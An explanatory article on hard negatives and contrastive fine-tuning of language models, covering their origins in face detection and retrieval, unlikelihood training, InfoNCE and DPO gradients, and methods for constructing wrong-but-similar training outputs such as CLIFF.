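# Hard negatives and contrastive fine-tuning of language models, and the risks of automatically built negatives

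## What is a hard negative, and why train a text generator on wrong answers?

A hard negative is a training example that closely resembles a right one but is wrong in the respect that matters. The term comes from computer vision and document search, where engineers train systems to tell relevant items from irrelevant ones. They have often found that a system learns more from irrelevant items it is likely to mistake for relevant ones than from irrelevant items picked at random. Researchers have since applied the idea to language models. They give the model a right output and a very similar wrong one, and adjust the model to make the right output more likely relative to the wrong one. This further training, which uses a loss that compares right and wrong outputs, is called contrastive fine-tuning.

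Supervised fine-tuning, the usual alternative, trains the model on right outputs only. It is simpler, and nobody has to produce wrong answers for it, so training on them needs some justification.

### One example and its vocabulary

Suppose a prompt tells a language model that every clinic in the region has a pharmacy and that a place called Arden has no pharmacy, then asks what follows about Arden. The correct answer is that Arden is not a clinic in the region. Here are some outputs the model might produce, with the name for each kind.

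| Output | Kind | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Arden is not a clinic in the region." | Positive | It follows from the premises, and training should make it more likely. |
| "Arden is a clinic in the region." | Hard negative | It contradicts the premises and differs from the positive by one word. |
| "Arden is not a clinic." | Hard negative, a subtler one | It does not follow, since Arden may be a clinic somewhere else. |
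| "Arden cannot be one of the region's clinics." | Hard positive | The wording differs from the positive and the conclusion is equally right. |
| "Tulips flower in spring." | Easy negative | It has nothing to do with the question. |

A false negative is an acceptable output mislabelled as wrong. If a program labels "Arden cannot be one of the region's clinics" as wrong because the string does not match the expected answer, training will push the model away from a correct conclusion. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a chosen output and a rejected output. In the simplest pair for this example, the prompt is the premises and the question, the chosen output is the positive, and the rejected output is "Arden is a clinic in the region".

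The two conclusions in that simplest pair differ only in the word "not", so a model could get every pair of this kind right by learning to favour conclusions that contain "not", without learning any logic. A giveaway like this, which comes from how the pairs were built, is called a construction artefact. Given the premise that Arden *is* a clinic in the region, the same habit would lead the model to write that Arden does not have a pharmacy.

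The subtler negative, "Arden is not a clinic", also contains "not", so the habit doesn't help against it, though a habit of keeping the phrase "in the region" would. It is also wrong in a different way. It may well be true, and the premises don't rule it out, but it doesn't follow from them. A person skimming the training data could easily miss the error.

### What right answers leave out

A language model is a probability distribution over texts. It breaks a text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and at each position it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability that depends on the tokens before it. The probability of the whole text is the product of these, which Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, write as

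$$p(x) = \prod_{t} p(x_t \mid x_{<t}).$$

To produce text, a program picks a token from the distribution at the current position, appends it and repeats the process at the next position. The probability of a text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which soon becomes tiny, so people work with its logarithm. This log-probability is the sum of the tokens' log-probabilities. It is never above zero, and a value closer to zero means the text is more likely. A sentence with probability 0.02 has a log-probability of about −3.9, and one with probability 0.01 has about −4.6.

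Supervised fine-tuning raises the log-probability of example outputs. The probabilities at each position sum to one, so raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others. Suppose the example output is "Arden is not a clinic in the region". After "Arden is", training raises the probability of "not" and lowers that of "a", which would have led to the false sentence. It also lowers the probability of "certainly", which could have led to a good sentence ("Arden is certainly not a clinic in the region"), and of "purple". The same rule lowers all three, and nothing in the example marks "a" as the error. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (2022) likewise criticizes cross-entropy, the standard loss, for treating tokens that one specifically wants to avoid no differently from tokens that are merely irrelevant.

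This would matter much less with unlimited examples and a perfect fit, because the model would give a near miss that never occurs in the data a probability close to zero. But fine-tuning sets are finite and the fit is never perfect. A rejected output labels a specific near miss as wrong, which the model would otherwise have to infer from the right answers.

### Where hard negatives came from

In *Example Based Learning for View-Based Human Face Detection*, Sung and Poggio (1994) trained a program to decide whether a 19-by-19-pixel patch of an image showed a face. Pictures of faces are easy to gather, but a representative sample of everything that is not a face is much harder to assemble. According to Shrivastava, Gupta and Girshick (2016), in *Training Region-based Object Detectors with Online Hard Example Mining*, they ran the partly trained detector, collected the patches it mistook for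 faces, added these to the non-faces and trained it again. *Human Face Detection in Visual Scenes* uses the same method, starting with 1,000 images of random pixels, which are extremely easy negatives, and collecting the rest during training. The method was called "bootstrapping" and later "hard negative mining". Detection needed it because a detector that slides a window over an image may examine 100,000 patches of background for every object, according to Shrivastava and colleagues, and the great majority of those patches are easy.

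A related idea comes from statistics. In *Noise-contrastive estimation*, Gutmann and Hyvärinen (2010) showed that one can fit a probability model by training a classifier to tell real data from artificial noise. The classifier learns how many times more likely each point is under the data distribution than under the noise distribution. If the noise distribution is known, one can use this ratio to recover the data distribution.

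Gutmann and Hyvärinen's longer 2012 paper, *Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalized Statistical Models, with Applications to Natural Image Statistics*, gives an early argument for hard negatives. If the noise is too unlike the data, the classification may be so easy that the system need not learn much about the data's structure. They offer this as an intuition that their theorems only partly justify, and they also prove that the choice of noise matters less as the amount of noise grows. They further show that the method cannot recover the distribution in regions where no noise ever falls. By analogy, a model that has only seen Arden's positive set contrasted with sentences about tulips has been taught nothing directly about "Arden is a clinic in the region".

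In *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013), Mikolov, Sutskever and colleagues simplified the method to train word vectors, which are lists of numbers that place words with similar uses close together. For each real pair of neighbouring words, their "negative sampling" draws a few random words, mostly easy negatives, and trains the model to tell the real neighbour from them. Between 5 and 20 random words were enough for small datasets, and as few as 2 to 5 for large ones. Unlike the original method, negative sampling does not approximately maximise the log-probability of the data, but Mikolov and colleagues said this did not matter because they only wanted good vectors.

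*FaceNet* (Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin, 2015) uses the terms "hard positive" and "hard negative" in describing a face-recognition system. The system learns from triplets: a photograph, a second photograph of the same person, and one of somebody else. Training should bring the first two closer together than the first and the third. Most triplets already meet this condition, so they contribute nothing to training. The useful ones contain a hard positive, where two pictures of one person lie far apart, or a hard negative, where pictures of two different people lie close together. In practice, the method selects only the negatives for hardness and uses every matching pair in the training batch. Schroff and colleagues warn that searching the whole dataset for the hardest examples would turn up many mislabelled and badly photographed faces. They also warn that the hardest negatives can make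 the model collapse early in training, so that it maps every face to the same point. They preferred "semi-hard" negatives, which lie farther from the first photograph than the matching one does, but only slightly.

The clearest measurements come from document search. In dense retrieval, a model turns the question and every passage into vectors and returns the passages whose vectors are closest to the question's. In *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020) used other questions' passages from the same training batch as negatives. These require no extra passages, but a model can usually reject them on topic alone, as *Phrase Retrieval Learns Passage Retrieval, Too* (2021) points out. For a hard negative, Karpukhin and colleagues used a passage that does not contain the answer but that BM25, a keyword-matching formula, ranks high for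 the question.

With 31 ordinary negatives per question, one of the top five passages contained the answer for 52.1% of the development questions. Adding one BM25 passage per question, shared across the batch, raised that to 65.0%. Using 127 ordinary negatives reached only 55.8%, so the number of negatives does not explain the gain. A second BM25 passage brought no further improvement (64.5%). But when each question had its own separate set of seven negatives, BM25 passages did only slightly better than random ones on the top five (50.0% against 47.0%) and slightly worse on the top twenty. The large gain therefore came from adding hard negatives to many easy ones, and this experiment gives little reason to think that hard negatives do as well alone.

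*Approximate Nearest Neighbor Negative Contrastive Learning for Dense Text Retrieval* (2020) went a step further with ANCE, a method in which the retriever finds its own negatives across the whole collection. In *Negative Sampling Techniques in Information Retrieval*, Wischounig, Abdallah and Jatowt (2026) compare results on MS MARCO, a benchmark for passage search. The score is higher when the first relevant passage is nearer the top of the list, with a maximum of 1. It was 0.261 with ordinary batch negatives, 0.299 with BM25 negatives and 0.330 with ANCE.

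A search for passages that look like right answers also finds right answers. *RocketQA* (2020) reports that, in a manual check of top-ranked passages not labeled as positives for 100 questions, about 70% were "actually positives or highly relevant". In *Fixing Data That Hurts Performance*, Thakur, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used language models to recheck a widely used training collection. More than half of its MS MARCO entries, which have about 25 hard negatives each, contained at least one false negative (a right answer labeled as wrong), though that figure includes any mistakes the models made. Relabeling the false negatives as positives raised the average retrieval score on 16 test sets from 0.508 to 0.515 for a small model and from 0.504 to 0.518 for a larger one. Deleting them helped the small model less (0.511) and did not help the larger one (0.502), so the larger model gained only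 when the passages were relabeled as positives.

### From scoring text to writing it

The face matcher, the word vectors and the retriever all compare things that already exist. A retriever can search 21 million passages, but it only has to rank a good one near the top. It succeeds if it scores Arden's positive at 5.1 and the hard negative at 4.9.

A generator has no list of candidates to choose from, so it must give a right answer enough probability to be produced in competition with every other text it could write. Suppose (the numbers are invented) it gives the positive a probability of 0.002 and the hard negative 0.001. It ranks the two correctly, but 997 times in a thousand it writes something else, which may be a good paraphrase or nonsense. Comparing the two sentences does not determine which. A generator therefore depends on the tie to actual probabilities that Mikolov and colleagues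 could discard.

Work on repetition shows both the appeal of training a generator on wrong outputs and the added difficulty. Welleck and colleagues trained a language model in the standard way and had it write by taking the likeliest token at each step. On average, 43% of the short word sequences in its continuations were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. They attributed this to the training objective, for two reasons. The objective covers the whole distribution and puts little emphasis on the top-ranked tokens, which are the ones the model uses when it writes. It also trains the model one token at a time on human text, so when the model writes for itself, small errors accumulate uncorrected. Their "unlikelihood training" keeps the usual objective and adds a penalty on particular tokens, such as those that have already appeared. In a second version, the model first writes a continuation,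 and the penalty falls on the sequences it repeats. This resembles the use of the face detector's false alarms, since the model's own errors supply the negatives. Fewer than 1,500 of these updates cut the repetition substantially.

The difficulty is that a generator's probabilities at each position sum to one, so lowering one token's probability must raise the combined probability of the others. A retriever's scores have no fixed total, so it can lower one passage's score and leave the rest alone. According to Welleck and colleagues' own analysis, when the penalty has full weight and the unwanted token holds more than half the probability, the update boosts every other token in the vocabulary. *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* cites this boost to irrelevant tokens as one reason the token-level version works poorly.

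Repetition is unusually easy to train against because a simple rule can identify the offending token. No such rule works for "Arden is a clinic in the region", because each word is harmless by itself and the sentence is wrong only given the premises. For errors like this, it makes more sense to compare whole outputs, which preference pairs allow. The best-known loss for such pairs, direct preference optimization (DPO), widens the gap between the log-probabilities of the chosen and rejected outputs, measured relative to a frozen copy of the model. A retriever's hard negatives are already in the collection and can be found by search, but a generator's have to be written, now mostly by other language models, logical reasoners and checking programs.

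## How does contrastive training change the probability of what a model writes?

Each training step adjusts the model's parameters to lower a loss, a number that falls as the model's probabilities get closer to what the trainers want. The step computes the loss's gradient, which measures how the loss changes when each parameter changes slightly, and shifts the parameters accordingly. The effect of a contrastive loss on a generator therefore depends on which probabilities these shifts raise and which they lower.

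Researchers have used three main kinds of loss on text generators. Unlikelihood training penalizes particular tokens, InfoNCE-type losses compare the model's internal representations, and DPO compares the probabilities of whole outputs. In all three cases, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a score before it writes, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by the total. Raising one token's score therefore lowers the probability of all the others.

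### Penalizing unwanted tokens

At position $t$ in a text, the unlikelihood loss of Welleck and colleagues is

$$\mathcal{L}_t = -\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) \;-\; \alpha \sum_{c \in C_t} \log\bigl(1 - p(c \mid x_{<t})\bigr).$$

Here $x_t$ is the actual next token, $x_{<t}$ is the text before it, $C_t$ is a set of unwanted tokens and $\alpha$ is the weight of the penalty. The first term is the ordinary supervised loss. Each unwanted token adds $-\log(1-p)$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives it. This penalty is 2.3 when $p$ is 0.9, 0.69 at 0.5, and only 0.01 at 0.01, so it is close to zero for tokens the model is already unlikely to write.

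The token-level version of the penalty fills $C_t$ with every earlier word of the text except the correct next one, while the sequence-level version fills it with the words of any phrase that the model has repeated in its own continuation. In a test on Wikipedia articles, the share of repeated four-word sequences fell from 44.2% to 28.3% with the token-level penalty, 13.7% with the sequence-level penalty, and 5.8% with both.

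The penalties made the model at most slightly worse at predicting human text. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts such text, and a perplexity of 25 means that the typical (geometric mean) probability it gives the correct word is 1 in 25. Perplexity was 25.64 with standard training, 26.72 with both penalties and 25.42 with the sequence-level penalty alone. Penalizing the model's own repetitions reduced repetition more than penalizing every earlier word, and did not harm prediction. Crowdworkers preferred the model with both penalties to the standard one in 82% of comparisons. This fell to 59%, which was not a statistically significant preference, when the standard model used nucleus sampling, which picks words at random from the likelier ones and also reduces repetition.

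Li, Roller and colleagues (2019), in *Don't Say That! Making Inconsistent Dialogue Unlikely with Unlikelihood Training*, applied the same loss to contradictions, which are much closer to the hard negatives in the Arden example. Their sentence pairs came from a dataset in which crowdworkers had tagged each sentence with the fact it states, and the dataset's makers had used the tags to infer which pairs were consistent and which were contradictory. Li and colleagues used the ordinary loss on the consistent replies and penalized every token of the contradictory ones. Before this training, their dialogue model had a perplexity of 12.5 on contradictions and 36.7 on neutral replies, meaning it assigned higher probability to the contradictions. Li and colleagues attribute this to word overlap, since a contradiction tends to reuse the words of the sentence it contradicts. After training, the perplexity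 was 248.9 on contradictions and 39.4 on neutral replies. Given one neutral and one contradictory reply, the model assigned higher probability to the neutral one 78% of the time, up from 18%.

In one example from Li and colleagues, the speaker does not like running. After training, "I love running" became less likely (its perplexity rose from 25.5 to 226.9) and "I despise running" became more likely (its perplexity fell from 29.9 to 9.4). But perplexity also rose from 17.5 to 26.6 in one noisier group of consistent replies, although the same kind of reply became slightly more likely in a second test with full dialogues. Li and colleagues measured all this on sentences they supplied to the model, and did not count how often the model contradicted itself in its own writing.

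The penalty applies to "I" and "running" as well as to "love". Because $-\log(1-p)$ grows with $p$, a harmless but probable word gets a larger penalty than an improbable wrong one. The supervised loss on the consistent replies has to offset the resulting drop in the probability of harmless words.

*A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* raises two objections to the token-level penalty. First, the penalty can boost irrelevant tokens, which happens at $\alpha = 1$ when an unwanted token has more than half the probability. If that token has a probability of 0.8, an unrelated token with probability 0.01 gets an upward push of 0.03 on its score, whereas the supervised loss alone would push it down by 0.01. Second, unwanted tokens can interfere with one another. If two of them have probabilities 0.6 and 0.1, raising the score of the less likely one reduces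 the total penalty by taking probability away from the more likely one, so the penalty's gradient promotes the less likely one.

Unlikelihood training also has a practical limit, because someone has to specify the unwanted tokens, as Lagutin, Gavrilov and Kalaidin (2021) point out in *Implicit Unlikelihood Training*. If a classifier gives a whole text a toxicity score, no single token is obviously at fault. They added a reinforcement-learning step that rewards the model for a good score on the whole text. They tested it only on repetition. In a small GPT-2 model, it reduced repeats from 5.6% with unlikelihood training to between 0.5% and 0.9%, depending on the settings, at about the same perplexity.

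### Comparing internal representations

At each position, a language model computes a long list of numbers, its hidden state, from which it derives the scores of the next token. A second family of losses works on these lists, or on averages of them over a sentence. The usual form is InfoNCE, a descendant of noise-contrastive estimation:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \frac{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(h,\,h^+)/\tau}}{e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(h,\,h^+)/\tau} + \sum_k e^{\,\mathrm{sim}(h,\,h_k^-)/\tau}}.$$

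Here $h$ might represent Arden's positive, $h^+$ a hard positive and each $h_k^-$ a negative. The function sim measures how similar two lists are, usually by the cosine of the angle between them, and the temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on the most similar negatives. With $\tau = 0.1$, the loss pushes about 3,000 times harder on a negative whose similarity is 0.9 than on one whose similarity is 0.1, so hard negatives dominate the gradient whenever a batch contains any. CLIFF, a method for training summarizers on incorrect summaries, adds this kind of loss to the supervised loss.

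The loss pulls the right sentences together and pushes the wrong ones away, but it contains no probability of writing anything. The model chooses between "not" and "a" from its hidden state after "Arden is", and the log of the odds between the two words is

$$h \cdot (w_{\text{not}} - w_{\text{a}}),$$

where each $w$ is the fixed list of numbers that the output layer holds for that word. A change in $h$ at right angles to $w_{\text{not}} - w_{\text{a}}$ leaves these odds exactly where they were, however far it moves the representation.

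If a near-identical positive and hard negative both begin with "Arden is", a model that reads from left to right has the same hidden state after those words in both sentences. The loss can therefore only separate the sentences by what comes later. This trains the model to tell them apart after it has read the word that differs, but generation requires it to choose that word. Some of the learning may carry over because both tasks use the same parameters, but the loss doesn't guarantee this.

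*A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective* contains a useful comparison. It fine-tuned the small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia text with several losses, including SimCTG, which pushes apart the hidden states at different positions in a text. It also proposed a loss of its own, which has the InfoNCE form but works on token scores:

$$\mathcal{L}_t = \log\Bigl(1 + \sum_{c \in C_t} e^{\,s_c - s_{x_t}}\Bigr),$$

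where $s_{x_t}$ is the score of the correct next token and $s_c$ that of an unwanted one. The loss falls when the correct token's score rises relative to the unwanted ones, and it exerts no direct push on the score of any other token. The experiment combined it with the supervised loss.

| Training | Repeated four-token sequences | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 50.9% | 18.01 |
| SimCTG (hidden states) | 49.5% | 18.12 |
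| Unlikelihood, token level | 33.9% | 18.93 |
| Noise-contrastive loss on token scores | 31.8% | 18.60 |
| Unlikelihood, token and sequence level | 14.4% | 18.88 |
| Contrastive token loss | 0.8% | 18.72 |
| Human text | 1.1% | – |

These figures are for text generated by choosing the most likely token at each step. Training on hidden states alone changed the model's representations but hardly changed what it wrote. SimCTG reached 0.9% only with a special decoding procedure that uses the hidden states to avoid tokens whose states resemble those of earlier tokens.

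The table doesn't show how much the boost to irrelevant tokens matters. Like the contrastive token loss, the noise-contrastive loss doesn't directly push irrelevant tokens up or down, yet it did only slightly better here than token-level unlikelihood. (Its advantage was larger with beam search, which keeps several candidate texts in play, at 30.5% against 44.8%.) The noise-contrastive loss treats the correct and unwanted tokens separately, while the contrastive token loss compares their scores directly, so this comparison probably accounts for much of the gain. The contrastive token loss also had higher perplexity than the supervised model on short texts of 50 tokens (64.0 against 26.0). On texts with little repetition, human evaluation showed no statistically significant difference between it and the combined unlikelihood training.

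### Comparing whole outputs

DPO came out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, developers train a reward model to predict which of two outputs people prefer, then train the language model to earn a high reward while staying close to the original model. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) showed how to do this without a separate reward model.

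Their derivation begins with the same aim as RLHF, which is to maximize the average reward minus $\beta$ times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's distribution has moved from the reference model's. The best possible model for a reward $r(x,y)$, where $x$ is the prompt and $y$ an output, is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

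It multiplies the reference model's probability $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ by a factor that grows with the reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the result so that the probabilities sum to one. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible output. But one can solve the equation for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

Rafailov and colleagues then use the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which the chance that people prefer one output to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. $Z(x)$ is the same for both outputs, so it drops out. What remains is a quantity one can call the margin,

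$$m = \beta\,(\Delta_\theta - \Delta_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \Delta_\bullet = \log \pi_\bullet(y_w \mid x) - \log \pi_\bullet(y_l \mid x),$$

with $\pi_\theta$ for the trained model, $y_w$ for the chosen output and $y_l$ for the rejected one. The DPO loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma(m)$, where $\sigma(m) = 1/(1+e^{-m})$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Computing it takes four log-probabilities, two from each model.

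In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO did as well as RLHF or better. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4 chose the DPO model's summary over the human-written one about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a model trained with PPO, the standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for RLHF. The rejected summaries in that dataset were ordinary model outputs that people had liked less, so the result is weak evidence about training on deliberately built near misses.

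For near misses it helps to split the log-probabilities up. The table does this for Arden's positive and hard negative, with invented numbers.

| Part of the sentence | Positive | Hard negative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Arden is" | −1.2 | −1.2 | 0 |
| Deciding token | "not": −1.6 | "a": −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Remaining text | "a clinic in the region": −1.5 | "clinic in the region": −1.9 | +0.4 |
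| Total | −4.3 | −4.0 | −0.3 |

The shared opening adds the same amount to both sums, so it cancels in the loss and in its gradient. DPO therefore does not penalize the model for writing "Arden is", whereas the unlikelihood penalty does.

At the deciding token, the difference between the two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two scores, because the softmax divides both by the same total. DPO therefore pushes the score of "not" up and the score of "a" down by equal amounts, and does not directly affect the other scores. For a single unwanted token, the contrastive token loss has the same formula as DPO with $\beta = 1$ and no reference model.

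The text after the deciding token does not cancel, even where the words are the same, because the model computes the probability of "clinic in the region" after "Arden is a" in one sentence and after "Arden is not a" in the other. Suppose training lowers the log-probability of the hard negative's remaining text from −1.9 to −4.9 and changes nothing else. The total difference goes from −0.3 to +2.7 and the loss improves, but after "Arden is" the model is still twice as likely to write "a" as "not". Once it has written "a", it is less likely to finish the false sentence, but it may write some other unfounded claim, such as "Arden is a hospital".

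### Why easy negatives soon contribute little

The gradient of the DPO loss for one pair is

$$-\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\bigl[\nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\bigr],$$

where $\nabla$ stands for the gradient with respect to the model's parameters. The bracket gives the direction of the change, towards the chosen output and away from the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-m)$ is a weight that depends on how far training has already separated the pair. It is 0.5 at a margin of 0, 0.27 at 1, 0.12 at 2 and about 0.018 at 4.

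Rafailov and colleagues report that a version of DPO without this weight can make the model degenerate. A log-probability has no lower limit, so a constant push against the rejected output would never stop. The unlikelihood penalty fades by itself as $p$ approaches zero, whereas DPO relies on the weight to reduce the push.

The main argument for hard negatives is that a pair's weight in training falls as its margin grows. If a batch of 64 pairs, the default size in Rafailov and colleagues' experiments, has 60 easy pairs already at a margin of 4 and four hard pairs still at 0, the easy pairs have a combined weight of 1.08 and the hard pairs 2.0. The hard pairs make up a sixteenth of the batch but have about two thirds of the weight, even though each easy pair takes as much computation as each hard one.

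When the trained model begins as a copy of the reference model, easy and hard pairs all have a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.5, whether the negative is the sentence about tulips or "Arden is a clinic in the region". Easy pairs then lose weight faster because their margins grow faster. The model can make tulips less likely in answers about clinics without affecting the positive, and learning a broad habit, such as staying on topic, increases the margin of every easy pair at once. Arden's positive and hard negative share most of their words, so most changes that make one more likely also make the other more likely, and the margin grows slowly.

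That overlap also weakens the argument somewhat. The bracket in the gradient is the difference between two similar gradients, so much of it cancels, and a hard pair may produce a smaller update than an easy one despite its larger weight. The main advantage of hard pairs is that the remaining update concerns the distinction that matters, but it may also include unwanted changes, like the one to the end of the false sentence.

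False negatives can also keep a high weight. If a pair labels a correct paraphrase as rejected while the other training data keep raising that paraphrase's probability, the margin may become negative. At a margin of −2, the weight is 0.88. A difficult but correctly labeled pair with the same margin gets the same weight.

### The reference model, beta and an added supervised term

*Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that only the trained model's probabilities vary during this kind of training, so the reference model affects the weight of a pair's update but not its direction. Because of the reference model, the margin measures how much the pair's relative probability has changed since training began, rather than which sentence the model currently ranks higher. Suppose the reference model gives the positive a log-probability of −6 and the hard negative −4, and training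 brings both to −5. With $\beta = 1$, the margin is 2 and the weight has dropped to 0.12, though the model finds the two sentences only equally likely. DPO can therefore largely stop updating the model on a pair before the positive becomes more likely than the negative.

The reference model is also supposed to keep the trained model from drifting, which is why *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes the KL constraint as implicit in the loss. The constraint is fairly loose because the loss depends only on the two outputs in each pair, so no term directly measures a change in the probability of a third output. Also, if one output is always the right one, as with a logical contradiction, the loss keeps falling however large the margin grows.

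In the standard pipeline, both outputs in a pair come from the reference model. When Rafailov and colleagues had only pairs from an unknown model, they first fine-tuned their own model on the chosen outputs and used the result as the reference. This step matters when another program wrote the hard negatives, because without it the reference model might give both outputs very little probability.

The parameter $\beta$ converts changes in log-probability into margin. In the RLHF objective, a higher $\beta$ penalizes moving away from the reference model more heavily. In the DPO loss, it determines how much the two outputs must separate before the weight becomes small. Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summaries. At 0.5, a margin of 4 means that the odds of the chosen output over the rejected one have grown by a factor of about 3,000. At 0.1, the factor is about $2 \times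 10^{17}$. A long output can reach this through small changes, since 40 units of log-probability spread over 100 tokens is only 0.4 per token. A short pair with one deciding word cannot easily do so. If training raises the odds of "not" over "a" from 1 to 2 to 99 to 1, and nothing else changes, the margin at $\beta = 0.1$ is 0.53 and the weight is still 0.37. With a low $\beta$, DPO therefore keeps widening the gap between the outputs in such a pair long after the model has learned to choose correctly.

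The DPO loss also depends only on the gap between the two outputs, and the gap can widen while both become less likely. If the positive falls from −4.3 to −6.3 and the hard negative from −4.0 to −10.0, the loss improves, although the model is now about seven times less likely to write the right sentence, an effect known as likelihood displacement. A common remedy is to add a supervised term:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma(m) \;-\; \lambda \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x),$$

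where $\lambda$ is its weight. The added term pushes up the positive's own probability, including that of the shared opening "Arden is", and doesn't fade as the margin grows. Unlikelihood training and the contrastive token loss both come with a supervised term already, and plain DPO is unusual in leaving it out. The disadvantage is the familiar one of supervised fine-tuning, which favours the exact wording of the example at the expense of equally good alternatives.

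### Losses in use in 2025 and 2026

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026), a textbook last revised in September 2026, divides training after a model's initial training on bulk text into three methods: supervised fine-tuning, preference fine-tuning, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a checker can judge the output. One chapter covers DPO and related losses, and the reinforcement-learning chapter covers PPO and newer algorithms such as GRPO, GSPO and CISPO. The book also covers on-policy distillation, in which a stronger model corrects text that the trained model has written. Unlikelihood training and InfoNCE do not appear in the chapter or section headings. A textbook's contents are only indirect evidence of what developers do, and Lambert notes that companies often keep leading work private.

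Lambert defines a contrastive loss as one computed by comparing examples rather than from each example independently. GRPO fits this definition. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, a checker or reward model scores them, and training makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. The negatives are the model's own failed attempts, so nobody has to write them. DPO accepts pairs from any source, so it is the usual loss for hard negatives that people or programs have built on purpose.

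## How are similar but wrong outputs written, and which kind teaches most?

Datasets of right answers are common, but few include a well-made wrong answer for each prompt. Training on near misses therefore requires producing tens of thousands of them, in practice with a program. These programs differ in where the error comes from and how much of the right answer they keep.

### Six ways to write a negative

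Many of the methods began in summarization, where a program can introduce errors into a correct summary of a news article. *CLIFF* (Cao and Wang, 2021) illustrates four of them on the summary "A 'rare' short-eared owl found emaciated in Flintshire is now recuperating well". The table adds two more methods, and the example for the fifth is invented.

| Method | Example |
|---|---|
| Editing a correct text | A program replaces "Flintshire" with "Bettisfield", another place in the article. |
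| Masking and refilling a span | A program blanks out "emaciated" and "Flintshire", and a language model fills the gaps with "dead" and "London". |
| Regenerating from a prefix | A summarizer keeps the opening as far as "found" and continues "in the grounds of a former coal mine". |
| Collecting a model's own mistakes | A summarizer, left to itself, writes "An injured golden owl found in a former coal mine in Lancashire". |
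| Asking for one deliberate error | A language model copies the summary but writes that the owl "has since died". |
| Training a model to produce errors | A model earns a reward for solving mathematics problems wrongly but convincingly. |

The simplest edit swaps a name for another of the same type. This doesn't require a language model, and the result stays fluent and very close to the original. But the program doesn't check that the result is false. If an article uses both a woman's maiden name and her married name, swapping them produces a false negative. *Improving Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization with Contrast Candidate Generation and Selection* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) used swapped names to train a classifier that chooses among corrected versions of a summary. Among 95 summaries that it changed, the share that annotators judged faithful to the article rose from 23.8%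 to 59.5%.

Edits can also target words other than names. *CO2Sum* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) uses a program to find the words that carry a summary's facts. The program deletes short spans from the summary and searches for a shortened version from which a language model can still predict the article's next sentence. It then replaces the remaining words with similar words from the article, such as "request" for "letter". On the CNN/Daily Mail news dataset, training without negatives scored 70.15 on QAGS, a checker that generates questions about a summary and looks for the answers in the article. Negatives made by replacing random words raised the score to 70.72, noun phrases to 71.18, names to 72.17, and the words found by the program to 72.82. QuestEval, a similar checker, showed no gain for any of the four (30.68 without negatives, and between 30.49 and 30.66 with them), so the ranking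 depends on which checker is used.

Liu and colleagues also found that comparing the two summaries over all their words made training unstable, because most of the words were the same. They computed the loss only at the replaced positions, which correspond to the deciding token in the Arden example.

Masking parts of a summary and refilling them introduces errors from outside the article. Cao and Wang had BART, a pretrained model that turns one text into another, fill the gaps without seeing the article. They kept a filled-in summary only if it contained a name that appeared in neither the article nor the original summary. A variant masks two related phrases, as in the owl example, and requires a new grammatical relation instead of a new name. But a model that cannot see the article may stray from its topic, which makes the negative easy to spot.

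Regenerating from a prefix avoids this because the summarizer takes the article as input. The shared prefix adds nothing to a DPO loss. Everything after it can change, so these negatives are often less similar to the positive than negatives made by editing.

Using a model's own mistakes as negatives targets the errors it needs to unlearn, without anyone having to guess what those errors look like. But telling the mistakes apart from the model's correct answers requires a checker or some indirect sign of error.

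The builder knows more about what is wrong with an output when the error is deliberate, because the builder can specify the type of error and tell the source model to copy everything else. The model may still fail to make a real error, or may repeat the same few errors.

### CLIFF

Cao and Wang began by finding out what errors summarizers make. Two annotators read 600 summaries by BART and a newer model, PEGASUS. Both models had been fine-tuned on two datasets, CNN/Daily Mail and XSum, whose summaries reword the article more freely. The annotators marked intrinsic errors, which garble something in the article, and extrinsic errors, which add something that neither the article nor Wikipedia supports. Extrinsic errors were more common, and on XSum they appeared in 58.7% of BART's summaries and 44.0% of PEGASUS's. The annotators' agreement was modest, with a kappa of 0.35 on XSum and 0.45 on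 CNN/Daily Mail, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

Two of the construction methods are based on the annotation. More than 55% of the intrinsic errors involved names, so one method swaps names. The models also tended to give a low probability to the first token of a name or number that was an extrinsic error. In a summary about the footballer Wayne Rooney, BART gave a probability of 0.92 to "Wayne", which was true but not in the article, and 0.10 to the start of "Manchester City", which was an error. Cao and Wang therefore collected summaries in which the first token of at least one name or number had a probability below 0.21, and used them as negatives.

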